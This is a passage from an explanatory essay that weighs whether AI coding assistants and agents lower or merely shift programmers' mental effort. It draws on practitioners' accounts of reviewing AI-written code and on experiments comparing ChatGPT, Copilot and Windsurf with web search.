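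Ptacek compared his reviewing to the eBPF verifier, the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether a small outside program may run inside it. The verifier accepts only programs that it can easily show to be safe, and rejects many others that are also safe. Ptacek likewise rejects any AI-written change that makes him hesitate, without working out whether it is right. He gives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ten tasks in the morning, picks out three or four results worth pursuing and prompts again for the rest.

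Lefkowitz's formula shows how this can be worthwhile despite the low success rate. If writing a prompt takes three minutes, glancing at the result takes two and he accepts one result in three, each accepted change takes fifteen minutes of his time, provided that he does something useful while the agent works. Once he starts studying the doubtful results, the time per accepted change rises back towards Grinberg's.

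Another commenter objected that a library or a template could produce code this routine without a model. Ptacek replied that more code ought to be routine, because programmers get into trouble by being clever. A harder problem is that code can look routine when it isn't. The function that rejoined the address cells looks like rote work, and a programmer new to pandas could easily miss the assumption inside it. Light reading is safe only for someone who can recognize rote code without reading it closely. Rote code also takes the least effort to search for. Most of the searches that Brandt and colleagues could classify were reminders, so the effort saved on each is small, though a programmer may need many in a week.

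### After the agents improved

In 2025, Willison's rule for production code, meaning code that other people rely on, was to commit nothing he could not explain to somebody else. That October, Willison (2025) suspected that a key skill with coding agents is sensing when not to review every line closely, and called this "deeply uncomfortable". Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, reports that he no longer reviews every line even of production code. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, compares the 2025 rule with what Willison wrote about a year later.

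His example is a small web service that runs a database query and returns the results, which he is confident Claude Code will get right. He compares the agent to another team in a large company that supplies a tool for resizing images. He would read that team's documentation, use the tool, and open its code only if something went wrong. He acknowledges that, unlike a team, Claude Code has no reputation to protect and can't be held accountable for its work. He also worries that each time unreviewed code works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when it is wrong. If he is less sure of the service than he would be after reading its code, part of the saving comes from checking less, which is consistent with the equal-effort claim.

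In March 2025, Willison disputed how hard it is to understand someone else's code. In August 2026, he disputed a different premise, that being responsible for code requires reading all of it. Willison (2026) wrote that the skill lies in instructing agents and verifying their changes with confidence, and that reading every line was never the most effective check.

Willison quotes a developer at Anthropic who oversaw the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the language Rust. The change added more than a million lines. The developer relied on adversarial code review and on a test suite with a million checks that works whatever language Bun is written in. Few new programs start with that many checks. When something went wrong, he fixed the process that generated the code rather than the code itself. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and he says barely anyone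 noticed.

In *Software 2.0* (August 2026), Aaron Stannard described a smaller project, ShellSyntaxTree, which breaks Bash and PowerShell commands into their parts. His AI assistant, Netclaw, uses the result to recognise commands that the user has already approved, so a parsing mistake could let through one that nobody approved. Stannard rarely reads the code. When he wrote, Codex had been working on it unattended for about two and a half days.

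He trusts this arrangement because the parser has a narrow job. It outputs the structure of a command without assessing its safety, and stops with a warning if the command is too complex. After each change, he reruns thousands of test commands, which takes under a minute. He also develops Netclaw, so he soon hears about mistakes the tests miss and adds them to the tests.

Stannard rejects the premise that responsibility means full understanding, but only for projects like ShellSyntaxTree. He says the project would not exist if he had to read its code, which more or less concedes Grinberg's point about the effort of reading. He thinks programmers should read most AI-written code, since ordinary applications handle users' data and secrets and take a lot of work to verify. Even on ShellSyntaxTree, he spends a lot of time on specifications and examples. The examples are the weak spot, because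 the Bash ones come from commands that AI agents had issued and he modelled the PowerShell ones on the same uses, whereas a security failure may well come from a command that nobody thought to include.

Lemmer-Webber thinks that people were bound to drift this way, because the great advantage of models is speed and reviewing their code takes that advantage away. Programmers therefore review less at each stage while telling themselves that they won't. To show how many bugs careful reading can miss, Lemmer-Webber cites an experiment by Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, who planted three bugs in about 100 lines of a voting-machine program and told expert reviewers where to look. One reviewer found two of the bugs within about 70 minutes. Three others found only the easiest, after two to four hours. Nobody found the third bug in about 20 hours of combined work. One of the reviewers later told Lemmer-Webber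 that everyone agreed the bugs were obvious once Yee and Wagner had pointed them out.

Lemmer-Webber concludes that people have no hope of reviewing everything that models produce. Yee and Wagner's result certainly counts against the view that correct code is easy to recognise. It counts almost as much against Grinberg's side, because the experts in the study read a short program closely, knowing that something was wrong with it, and still could not vouch for it. However, Yee and Wagner chose bugs that an insider could use to rig an election, and reviewers may find ordinary mistakes more easily.

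## The argument that the effort changes kind

Grinberg and Ptacek disagree about how much effort an assistant saves. Others think the total is not very informative, because the programmer is now doing different work. Nolan Lawson, a JavaScript programmer, writes in a blog post, *AI ambivalence*, that he was surprised by how capable Claude Code was. It has nearly replaced Stack Overflow for him, because he distrusts the answers from both but gets them faster from Claude Code. But he feels "like a babysitter", repeatedly reading through reams of code for bugs. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code in the editor. One of the programmers welcomed a similar change, saying, "It's nice to have code to review instead of write".

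Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, calls this a shift from production to "critical integration", in which people evaluate a model's output and fit it into their own work. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, compares the user to a manager.

The third view holds that programmers using AI assistance spend less effort producing code and more on specifying, judging and supervising. It concludes that there is no single answer to whether total effort rises or falls. This doesn't follow, because different kinds of work, such as writing and editing, can still be compared by how tiring they are. To support that conclusion, its defenders have to show that total effort falls for some tasks or people and rises for others.

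### Reading search results and reading one answer

Programmers who search for code and adapt it already do a good deal of judging, so the third view also needs a reason why judging a model's answer is different. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that search engines retrieve existing content, whereas a model generates new content and may answer the same request differently next time. For a programmer, much of the difference is in what surrounds the code.

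Suppose the forum thread about the broken CSV file offers three solutions, which are to skip the bad rows, to use a function that joins the split cells, or to ask whoever exports the file to put quotation marks around the addresses. Comparing them takes effort, but it shows the programmer that she has a choice and that the best fix may need no code. The assistant gave her only the joining function, which spared her the comparison but left her to think of the alternatives herself or ask for them.

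Seeing more alternatives from the same model only partly solves this. Copilot could show up to ten suggestions in a separate pane, and some of Barke's participants used the pane the way they had used Stack Overflow. Five of the 20 disliked it and said it added to their load, and one of them spent a long time trying to tell the suggestions apart. Others trusted a function more when several suggestions used it. But suggestions from one model can easily share a mistake, whereas people who recommend a function on a forum have at least partly independent experience.

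A forum page may also include a comment warning that "skip" silently deletes rows, in which case someone else has already done part of the checking. A chat assistant explains its code too, but if the code is based on a wrong assumption about the file, the explanation probably will be as well.

A programmer who finds code online can check its date, its votes and the site's reputation in seconds, though these clues are fallible. A model writes right and wrong code in the same tidy style, so she has to find any reason for doubt in the code itself. A fast answer may also mislead her. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged answers more correct because they appeared sooner. They also cite evidence that fast web searches inflate people's confidence in what they will remember, so speed may mislead searchers too.

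These differences suggest that a programmer using an assistant has less cognitive load before the code arrives and more per line afterwards. An assistant that searches the web and links to its sources reduces these differences only if she opens the links, which means doing part of the search-and-adapt work again.

### Acceleration and exploration

Barke and colleagues gave each participant a programming task of 20 to 40 minutes, asked them to talk as they worked, and used the recordings to classify what they did. They found two modes of using Copilot. In acceleration, the programmer knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses it to find a starting point or compare options.

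Their example of acceleration is Axel, a composite based on sessions they observed. He has to read rules of the form "AB => C" from a file and has already divided the problem into small steps. When he starts a line, Copilot completes it with the right call to split the rule at the arrow. He accepts it in a fraction of a second because it matches the line he had in mind. His load should be low, since he has already done the hard thinking and Copilot saves him from recalling a function's name. Like other reminders, this saves only a little effort on each line.

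A long suggestion could reverse that prediction. One participant looked at 16 unrequested lines for four seconds and said, "Oh God, no. Absolutely not". Another said that when he already had the full line in his head, a suggestion several lines long forced him to stop typing, read it and decide whether he wanted it. Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study, all citing such distractions.

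Exploration is more like searching for code. Emily, the other composite, knows Python but not its plotting library, matplotlib. She describes the histogram she wants in a comment, studies three suggestions, copies part of one and runs it to see the chart. Her load should be high, because she has to learn the library while judging code that she couldn't yet have written herself. A tutorial would have put her in a similar position. Copilot saves her some searching and adapting, and she can check the chart by looking at it.

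When the fault is harder to see, the saving can disappear. Copilot wrote code for one participant that opened a file in read-only mode, so his program failed when it tried to write to the file. He didn't understand the code well enough to find the cause, spent a long time on an unrelated fix and never finished the task.

The participants spent a total of 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 accelerating. That ratio is weak evidence about ordinary working days, because Barke and colleagues deliberately included tasks with unfamiliar libraries. One participant who worked out his puzzle early spent 15.8 minutes accelerating and 3.4 exploring. Nobody measured mental load, so the predictions for Axel and Emily are inferences from what the participants did and said.

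Coding agents make the distinction less clear. A programmer who knows exactly what she wants may still get back a change of several hundred lines, the kind of output that broke the concentration of Barke's participants. Knowing what she wants helps her judge the change, but she can no longer recognise it at a glance.

### Managing one's own judgement

Tankelevitch and colleagues explain the new work in terms of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Like a manager, the user of a model has to decide what to delegate, know what she wants and judge the result.

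It is harder to know what you want when you delegate the work. A programmer who writes the joining function herself has to decide which cells to join when she reaches that line. If she asks a model to write it, she has to anticipate that choice, or the model will make it for her. Models accept anything from a vague wish to near line-by-line instructions. Sarkar and colleagues, cited by Tankelevitch and colleagues, argue that this range makes it difficult to match a request to what the system can do. When the answer is bad, she can't easily tell whether the request was unclear, the task was too hard for the model or she was unlucky.

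To judge the output well, she also needs to know how reliable her own judgement is. Suppose she reviews ten functions, feels 70% sure that each is correct, and seven are. Her confidence is well calibrated because it matches her overall accuracy. But it has no resolution, because it is the same for the good functions and the bad ones, so she can't use it to choose which to test again. Longer code may make the problem worse. In experiments, the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less confident they were in the answer they accepted. If they treat code the same way, they will check a 300-line change less strictly than a ten-line one.

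Deciding how much to rely on the model is a separate task that recurs throughout the day. One programmer turned off Copilot's automatic suggestions and used it only for repetitive code or when he was curious what it would suggest. Not everyone makes this decision well. People with less confidence in their own ability rely more on outside aids such as reminders, even after researchers control for their performance.

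None of this shows that the total load rises. Tankelevitch and colleagues treat metacognitive demand as one part of cognitive load, so an assistant could increase that demand and still lower the total. They also say that metacognition matters equally for using search engines. Their evidence on prompting and daily workflows comes largely from studies of people using generative AI, including programmers using Copilot, but their evidence on self-confidence is less direct because it comes mainly from studies of memory tests, puzzles and AI systems that give advice.

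### Supervising agents

The comparison with a manager fits coding agents better than it fitted Copilot. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) started from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. They watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised the work. From these they derived seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the reusable guidance they give their agents. Only the manual fix is named for hands-on coding. In Reddit discussions, they found that developers concentrated their effort on planning so they could manage the demands of the later stages.

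Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. The third view predicts this combination. But users skip some of this supervision. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Such actions include running commands and reading files, and their effects may not appear in the code.

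*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes something similar among software engineers working with Cline, a coding agent. The engineers put the most mental effort into planning and the least into evaluating the result. They chose the easiest check that showed the task was complete, and thought harder only if it failed. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study based on interviews and online comments, describes a more extreme practice, vibe coding, in which people build software by conversing with a model and do "little to no code reading and writing".

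Other vibe coders use a good deal of judgment. *Vibe coding* (2025) analyses videos of programmers thinking aloud as they work, and finds that they used their expertise to manage prompts, evaluate code quickly and decide when to take over. But these programmers chose to film themselves and may be more careful than most.

The programmer always does less work to produce code, but how much work she does to judge it instead varies a great deal. When she does little judging, she saves effort but is less sure of the code.

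### Reading and writing in the brain

If reading and writing code are different mental activities, replacing one with the other changes the kind of work a programmer does. In *Neurological Divide*, Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2020) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to study 30 computer science students as they typed inside the scanner. The students had 30 seconds to fill a gap in a sentence or a program and 60 seconds to write a longer answer in prose or code. Writing prose involved left-hemisphere regions associated with language, while writing code relied more on right-hemisphere regions associated with attention, working memory, planning and spatial thinking.

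The argument that reading and writing code differ is indirect, because Krueger and colleagues had nobody read code for comparison. Earlier brain-imaging studies had suggested that reading code resembles reading prose, so if writing code doesn't resemble writing prose, reading and writing code probably differ too. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) also casts doubt on the claim that reading code resembles reading prose.

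Even a direct comparison would leave the main question open, because two activities can use different parts of the brain and be equally tiring. The students also wrote tiny programs without searching or using AI. Searching for code and adapting it already involves a lot of reading, so a difference between reading and writing matters less for someone who used to search than for someone who used to write everything herself.

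### What would refute it

The mild claim would be wrong if recordings showed programmers dividing their effort among specifying, judging and producing in the same way with an assistant as with search. That seems unlikely, at least for agents. The strong claim is easier to refute. If programmers who were equally sure of their code with either method had less cognitive load with AI on every kind of task, the answer would be that AI lowers the load, however much the work had changed.

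In their simple forms, the three views predict different results for AI compared with search when the programmer has to be equally sure of the code:

| View | Familiar task, short code | Unfamiliar library, faults hard to see | Load during the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking cancels the saving | Same or higher | Same or higher | Checking uses up whatever the assistant saved |
| AI lowers the load | Lower | Lower | Lower mainly before the code arrives |
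| Effort changes kind | Lower | Same or higher | More specifying and judging, less producing |

An average over all tasks can't distinguish between these views. Suppose an assistant lowers a workload score by ten points on familiar tasks and raises it by ten on unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the average difference is zero, as the equal-effort claim predicts, even though the workload changed on every task.

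Mixed results don't prove that the effort changes kind. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, cites some sources that report reduced load and others that report increased load. This could be because some programmers checked their code and others didn't. Differences in brain signals are also ambiguous. Burelli and colleagues call AI-assisted programming "a cognitively distinct activity", but the signs of lower engagement they recorded could also mean that people were doing less.

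The third view is testable only if its defenders say beforehand which tasks will be easier with AI and which will be harder, since otherwise they could answer any result with "it depends". An experiment could then give the same programmers familiar and unfamiliar tasks, some with an assistant and some with search, require equally reliable code with either tool, and measure cognitive load at each stage.

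## Experiments comparing AI help with web search

The most direct tests of the equal-effort claim are experiments in which the control group searched the web. Many other studies compare AI with no AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports that code suggestions and chat both lowered developers' perceived workload compared with working without generative AI. That result doesn't tell us how AI compares with search. None of the experiments below asked participants to be equally sure of their code with either tool, so it matters how much they checked it.

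### Early comparisons

Researchers compared code generation with search before ChatGPT existed. For *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2022), Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig built a plugin for PyCharm, a Python editor. Given a description in English, the plugin offered code from a small neural network next to examples retrieved from Stack Overflow. Developers solved Python tasks with or without the plugin, and could search the web either way. Most of them liked the plugin, but Xu and colleagues could not show that it made them faster or their programs more correct.

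Results were mixed with ChatGPT too. In 2023, Jinrun Liu and colleagues gave one group of students ChatGPT and another Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT group wrote better code for algorithm puzzles and library tasks, while the Stack Overflow group did better at debugging. In *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*, Nam and colleagues (2024) built GILT, an assistant that explains code inside the editor using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their 32 participants completed more tasks with GILT than with web search, but they weren't significantly faster and didn't understand the code significantly better.

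Programmers often said that asking a model was quicker than searching the web. In *The Programmer's Assistant* (2023), 17 participants who tried a chat assistant felt it was faster, partly because its answers applied to their own code, though this was only their impression.

Few of these early studies measured cognitive load. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, found six that used the NASA-TLX questionnaire, with mixed results, and none that used sensors. In another study in the review, students doing programming exam tasks reported less mental effort with Google's chatbot Bard than with search engines.

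### Felt effort on short problems

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, September 2026) describes an experiment that measured load in more detail. The participants were computer science students at the University of New South Wales who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. They had 30 minutes to solve three increasingly difficult problems in C, each of which required them to complete one unfinished function in a short program. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use only ChatGPT-4.5, and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off.

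After each problem, the students rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The table gives the average ratings and times.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with Google | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Effort with ChatGPT | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Minutes with Google | 3.9 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Minutes with ChatGPT | 4.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

On the easiest problem, ChatGPT saved neither effort nor time. On the other two, the Google group reported clearly more effort. The groups differed in how effort rose across the problems, but this difference is only just statistically significant after Bergh and Vassar correct for running four such tests (p = 0.047). Participants' ratings of difficulty rose in both groups without a significant difference between them, so the ChatGPT users seem to have noticed that the problems were getting harder without having to work much harder.

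The ratings can't show whether searching was more tiring per minute than using ChatGPT. The Google group worked for 24 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group for 16, and students may well report more effort simply because they worked longer.

The ChatGPT group saved effort and still wrote more correct programs, which earned 89% of the available points in automated tests, compared with 69% for the Google group's. Bringing the searchers' code up to the same standard would presumably have taken them more effort, so the difference in correctness, if anything, biases the effort comparison in favor of search.

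However, people can submit correct code without having good reason to be sure it is correct. Immediately afterwards, 22 of the 26 Google users could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, but only 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users could. On a longer quiz about the problems, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Memory is an imperfect measure of understanding, and some of the gap may come from the extra time the Google users spent with the material. Still, many ChatGPT users probably couldn't have vouched for their code without studying it further, and in the study the researchers' tests checked it for them.

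The ChatGPT group also worked in two ways. Fifteen students pasted in the instructions or the starting code and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The averages combine both kinds of user, and Bergh and Vassar, who had not planned for this split, did not compare effort between the two. If the students who pasted account for most of the drop in effort, the experiment provides little evidence about programmers who use AI carefully.

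They also recorded the students' heart rate and pupil width, and found no significant difference between the groups in how either changed from problem to problem. Because of poor signals, only about a third of the problems had usable heart data. The pupil data are more complete but hard to interpret. Students rated the later problems as harder, and higher load should widen pupils, but their pupils were narrower on average than during the first problem. Everyone did the problems in the same order, so the narrowing may reflect something that builds up over a session, such as fatigue or getting used to the screen. The sensor data therefore neither confirm nor contradict the ratings.

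### Tasks the assistant could not finish alone

ChatGPT could solve each of the C problems completely if a student gave it the full instructions, whereas Basha, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2025) at the University of British Columbia chose tasks for *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* that current tools could help with but not reliably complete. They mainly tested whether men and women use the tools differently, and found no significant difference. Because every participant worked once with AI and once with the web, the experiment also tests the equal-effort claim.

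Basha and colleagues published their plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results. They aimed for 54 participants but had recruited 39 when the results appeared in May 2026, all of them graduate students or senior undergraduates in computing. Each participant wrote two Python programs, one that collects film listings from a website and one that logs changes to the files in a folder. For one program they used Windsurf, an AI coding tool with chat and completion. For the other they could use any website or search result that did not involve AI. The researchers varied which task and which tool came first.

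A 15-item questionnaire after each program asked separately about intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. These are the averages for all 39 participants, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Type of load | With Windsurf | With the web |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Extraneous | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Germane | 5.7 | 6.1 |

The largest difference was in extraneous load, which fits the view that AI removes the bookkeeping of search. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a higher extraneous load rating were about four times as great with the web as with Windsurf, and the odds of a higher intrinsic load rating were almost three times as great. The difference in germane load, the productive kind, was not significant.

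Basha and colleagues report these results inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that the reductions in load were not statistically significant and that Windsurf improved the programs' handling of edge cases. In the results section, the reductions in intrinsic and extraneous load are significant and the improvement in edge cases is not. The results section is the better guide because it gives the calculations, but it reports exactly the same statistics for basic correctness and for edge cases. This suggests a copying error, so the correctness results deserve little weight.

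Participants took about 11 minutes longer with the web, but this difference was not significant either. The experiment may have been too small to detect it. Basha and colleagues calculated that 16 participants would give a 95% chance of finding a medium-sized effect, but a standard calculation for comparing the same people under two conditions gives more than 80.

They conclude that Windsurf moved effort from writing code to verifying and debugging it, which would explain why lower load did not save time. But their recordings suggest that more of the time went into repeated attempts than into careful checking. About 61% of the code that participants submitted came from Windsurf, and they changed only about 4% of what it generated. When a program failed, many deleted the code, asked for a new version and pasted that in. One participant said, "I made minimum effort to really understand what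 it wrote".

This weakens the result as evidence against the equal-effort claim, because participants who paste and rerun code naturally report less load than those who check it. But the web users weren't necessarily surer of their code. One said, "I honestly am not too sure if my code is correct at all".

### Whether the search condition was fair

Both experiments took AI away from students who were used to it. In the British Columbia study, 29 of the 39 participants said they used code generation tools always or most of the time. In the New South Wales study, two Google users who never reached the third problem had tried to use the search engine like a chatbot and got few relevant results. People with more experience searching the web and reading documentation might find searching less tiring than these students did, so the experiments may overstate how much AI reduces cognitive load.

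Both experiments also put the assistant at a disadvantage by barring AI users from the web. One of the British Columbia participants found this "incredibly frustrating". Programmers at work can check a model's answer against the documentation in a few seconds, and many assistants now search the web themselves. Both teams excluded the AI summaries that Google shows above its results, which gave them a clean comparison with older web search, but not with what most people see when they search today.

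### What students do with the time

Some experiments did not measure cognitive load but show which parts of search an assistant removes. In *To Google or To ChatGPT?*, Kumar, Prol and colleagues (2025) asked 32 students at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur to learn two ideas in JavaScript, a language they did not know. One was currying, which turns a function that takes several inputs into a chain of functions that take one each. The other was a function that runs as soon as the program defines it. Students had 15 minutes per idea, using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 for one and the web, including videos, for the other.

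ChatGPT users spent 26% of their time finding information (roughly four minutes) and web users 22% (three and a half), although prompting might be expected to save time by replacing searching, scanning and judging relevance. ChatGPT users had to think of prompts, write them and scroll back through earlier answers. They also sent more prompts in total than web users sent queries, 237 compared with 148, and were more likely to follow up on an earlier question. The students were learning an idea and had no program to adapt, so the experiment leaves out much of the work that an assistant might save.

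The students did little checking in either condition, and they checked in similar ways. About two thirds opened the code editor at some point, but it took up only about a tenth of their time. Seven mentioned using it only to verify code from ChatGPT, and five mentioned using it only to verify code from websites.

Students scored -0.69 on average in a quiz on currying after learning about it from ChatGPT, and 2.0 after learning about it from the web. Scores could range from -8 to 8 because wrong answers lost marks. There was no significant difference on the easier idea or in a debugging task. The model was several generations behind those of 2026, but outdated answers probably don't explain the gap, because its explanations of both ideas were consistently correct in pilot tests. Kumar and colleagues suggest that narrow questions may have given students a narrow view of the subject, whereas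 a web page covers what its author thinks a beginner needs.

They say that students found the harder idea "easier to learn" from the web, but they base this on quiz scores, not ratings of effort. Under cognitive load theory, a student could learn more from the web and still find it more tiring.

### Better work with ChatGPT

Two other experiments found that students programmed better with ChatGPT. In a study presented in April 2026, *Examining Undergraduate Students' Thinking Processes and Programming Performance*, students who used ChatGPT performed significantly better than those who used Google. They moved back and forth between asking questions and refining their solutions, while the Google users spent more of their thinking on developing a solution themselves. This fits the view that ChatGPT changes the kind of effort students make. But revising may be as tiring as developing, and how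 often students switch between activities doesn't show how hard each activity is.

In a pilot reported in *Comparing ChatGPT and Traditional Online Search for Learning R Programming*, Lal (2026) randomly assigned 20 second-year students in a data analytics class to ChatGPT or web search. None had used R before. They had to load a dataset, explore it and draw several charts. Students rated ChatGPT 4.9 out of 5 for ease of use and web search 3.3. In written comments, the web group mentioned information overload seven times and the ChatGPT group twice. One web user complained that the results "often contradicted each other".

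Lal interprets this as a reduction in cognitive load. Ease of use is related to load, but someone can find a tool easy to use and still find the task demanding. The ChatGPT users seem to have still had work to do, since their comments mentioned trouble understanding responses four times, compared with six in the web group. Lal acknowledges that novelty may also have raised the ChatGPT users' ratings.

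He reports average marks of 91 for the ChatGPT group and 85 for the web group. But the web group's averages on the five parts of the assignment add up to 76, so either the total or some of the parts must be wrong, and the gap could be 15 points instead of 6. With ten students in each group, the pilot is best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

### Lower load with weaker reasoning

Larger experiments outside programming have compared the cognitive load of using AI with that of searching the web. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, gave 91 German university students 20 minutes to find out whether the mineral nanoparticles in some sunscreens are a health risk. They assigned 44 students to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and 47 to Google. The students then wrote a recommendation to a fictional friend, without notes.

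The ChatGPT group reported lower load of all three types than the Google group, on a scale from 1 to 7. Intrinsic load was 3.2 compared with 4.4, extraneous load 3.0 compared with 4.0, and germane load 3.1 compared with 4.8. The ChatGPT group also gave weaker reasons for their advice, mentioning an average of 1.2 relevant points out of a possible seven, compared with 1.9 in the Google group. The two groups' recommendations were about equally varied.

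Stadler and colleagues think the ChatGPT users reasoned less well because they engaged less deeply with the material. Consistent with this, the difference in germane load statistically accounted for the difference in reasons. However, their example of a germane-load question is whether it was difficult to connect the central content, which sounds more like a measure of confusion than of productive effort. All students also had to spend the full 20 minutes, and ChatGPT users may have finished early and waited, which could have lowered their ratings.

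Low load can therefore mean that people did less of the thinking that the task required. This result only partly carries over to code, because a program can be tested and may pass even if the programmer reasoned poorly, while a student can't test a recommendation about sunscreen in this way. For example, Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users produced better code but remembered it less well.

*Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use by letting chatbot users verify answers on the web. The participants, mostly university-educated adults in Quebec, answered 12 questions on general topics, such as threats to sea turtles, in 75 to 100 words each. The researchers analysed data from 27 people who used Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and 29 who used only the web. The chatbot users rated the mental demand at 4.4 out of 10, compared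 with 5.7 for the web users, and the two groups' answers were equally accurate. The groups did not differ significantly on a surprise memory test.

Seventeen of the 27 chatbot users verified at least one answer on the web. They scored 51% on the memory test, compared with 30% for the ten who never did. Users chose whether to verify, so those who did may have remembered more because they were more curious or careful. Although most chatbot users did some checking, the group as a whole reported less mental demand. Marois and colleagues caution that the evidence for this difference is weak. Neither group worked especially hard, as both copied about half or more of their answers unchanged.

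### The studies compared

| Study | People and task | AI tool and search control | Load with AI | Other results with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 first-course students, three C problems | ChatGPT-4.5, Google | Lower felt effort on the harder problems; sensors inconclusive | Better code, less time, weaker recall |
| Basha and colleagues | 39 students, two Python programs | Windsurf, websites without AI | Lower intrinsic and extraneous load | No reliable difference in time or correctness |
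| Bard study in *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* | Students, programming exam tasks | Google Bard, search engines | Lower felt effort | – |
| Lal | 20 students, charts in R | ChatGPT, web search | Not measured; students found the tool easier | Higher marks, with errors in the totals |
| *Examining Undergraduate Students' Thinking Processes and Programming Performance* | Undergraduates, programming tasks | ChatGPT, Google | None reported | Better performance, more revising |
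| Kumar and colleagues | 32 students, learning two JavaScript ideas | GPT-3.5, websites and videos | Not measured | Weaker quiz result on the harder idea |
| Stadler and colleagues | 91 students, sunscreen safety (not programming) | GPT-3.5, Google | Lower on all three types | Weaker reasons |
| Marois and colleagues | 56 adults, general questions (not programming) | Phi-3 with web access, web only | Lower mental demand | Similar accuracy and memory |

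Only three of these experiments measured cognitive load in people who were programming and compared AI with real web search. All three found that AI lowered load, but they relied mainly on students' own ratings. None tested professional developers or a coding agent, and none required the two groups to check their work to the same standard.

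## How much effort it takes to check AI-written code

The experiments with web search didn't require careful checking, so they don't show how much effort it takes. Grinberg and Ptacek, both speaking from experience, disagree about this. Researchers have since timed programmers as they checked code, tracked their eye movements and given them faulty code to repair.

### Four ways to check

Programmers check code by reading it, running it, testing it and comparing it with what they wanted, and each step catches different mistakes. For example, a programmer who reads the function that rejoins the split addresses in the CSV file can see what it will do with any file, including next month's, if she notices its assumption about where the stray comma is. Running it takes seconds and shows whether the file loads. Testing it on rows with known answers shows how it handles those rows. Comparing it with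 what she wanted means asking whether to rejoin the addresses at all or have the export fixed instead, which she can't learn from running or testing the code. If she wrote the prompt, she knows what she wanted, but anyone else who reads the code has to work that out first.

Running the code seems to be the most common check among scientists who program. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with AI, most often with ChatGPT. About 53% of the accounts mentioned running the code, 19% reading it, 3% using a test suite and 2% asking another person, though some researchers may have read the code without saying so. Worryingly, the researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to how they had checked the code. Those who trusted the tool more, or felt more capable of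 doing the task alone, were more confident.

Thorough reading is uncommon elsewhere too. In a survey of 116 people reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Studies of ordinary behaviour therefore mostly measure the effort of light checking, which is not what the equal-effort claim is about.

### How long it takes

The best-known figure for checking time comes from a study of an early version of GitHub Copilot, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). In it, 21 programmers used Copilot on short tasks, then watched a recording of their session and labeled each stretch with one of twelve activities. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.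 Sessions lasted about 12 minutes, so the programmers spent roughly three minutes verifying suggestions and one and a half editing them.

These percentages understate checking in one respect, because running, testing and debugging were labeled separately. They are also weak evidence for or against the equal-effort claim, because nobody in the study worked without Copilot. A programmer who spent three minutes verifying might have saved ten minutes of writing or none. Accepted suggestions averaged only about 70 characters, closer to a line of code than to what an assistant returns today.

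Programmers often postpone checking AI-written code. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted a suggestion 61 times with the intention of verifying it later, sometimes because they wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. These suggestions took 3.3 seconds each to verify when only the time before acceptance was counted, but 15.2 seconds when later checking was included. Programmers edited 53% of these suggestions after accepting them, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. A tool's record of how fast people accept its code can therefore miss most of the time they spend checking it.

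With coding agents, some of the checking happens before the code is finished. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers using Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, watched the agent work live for 84% of their prompts, although they could have done other work while it ran. For 23% of prompts, watching was their only validation. They also reviewed the changes or the agent's explanation after 75% of its responses. Waiting and checking overlapped for these developers, so adding the two times together would count some minutes twice.

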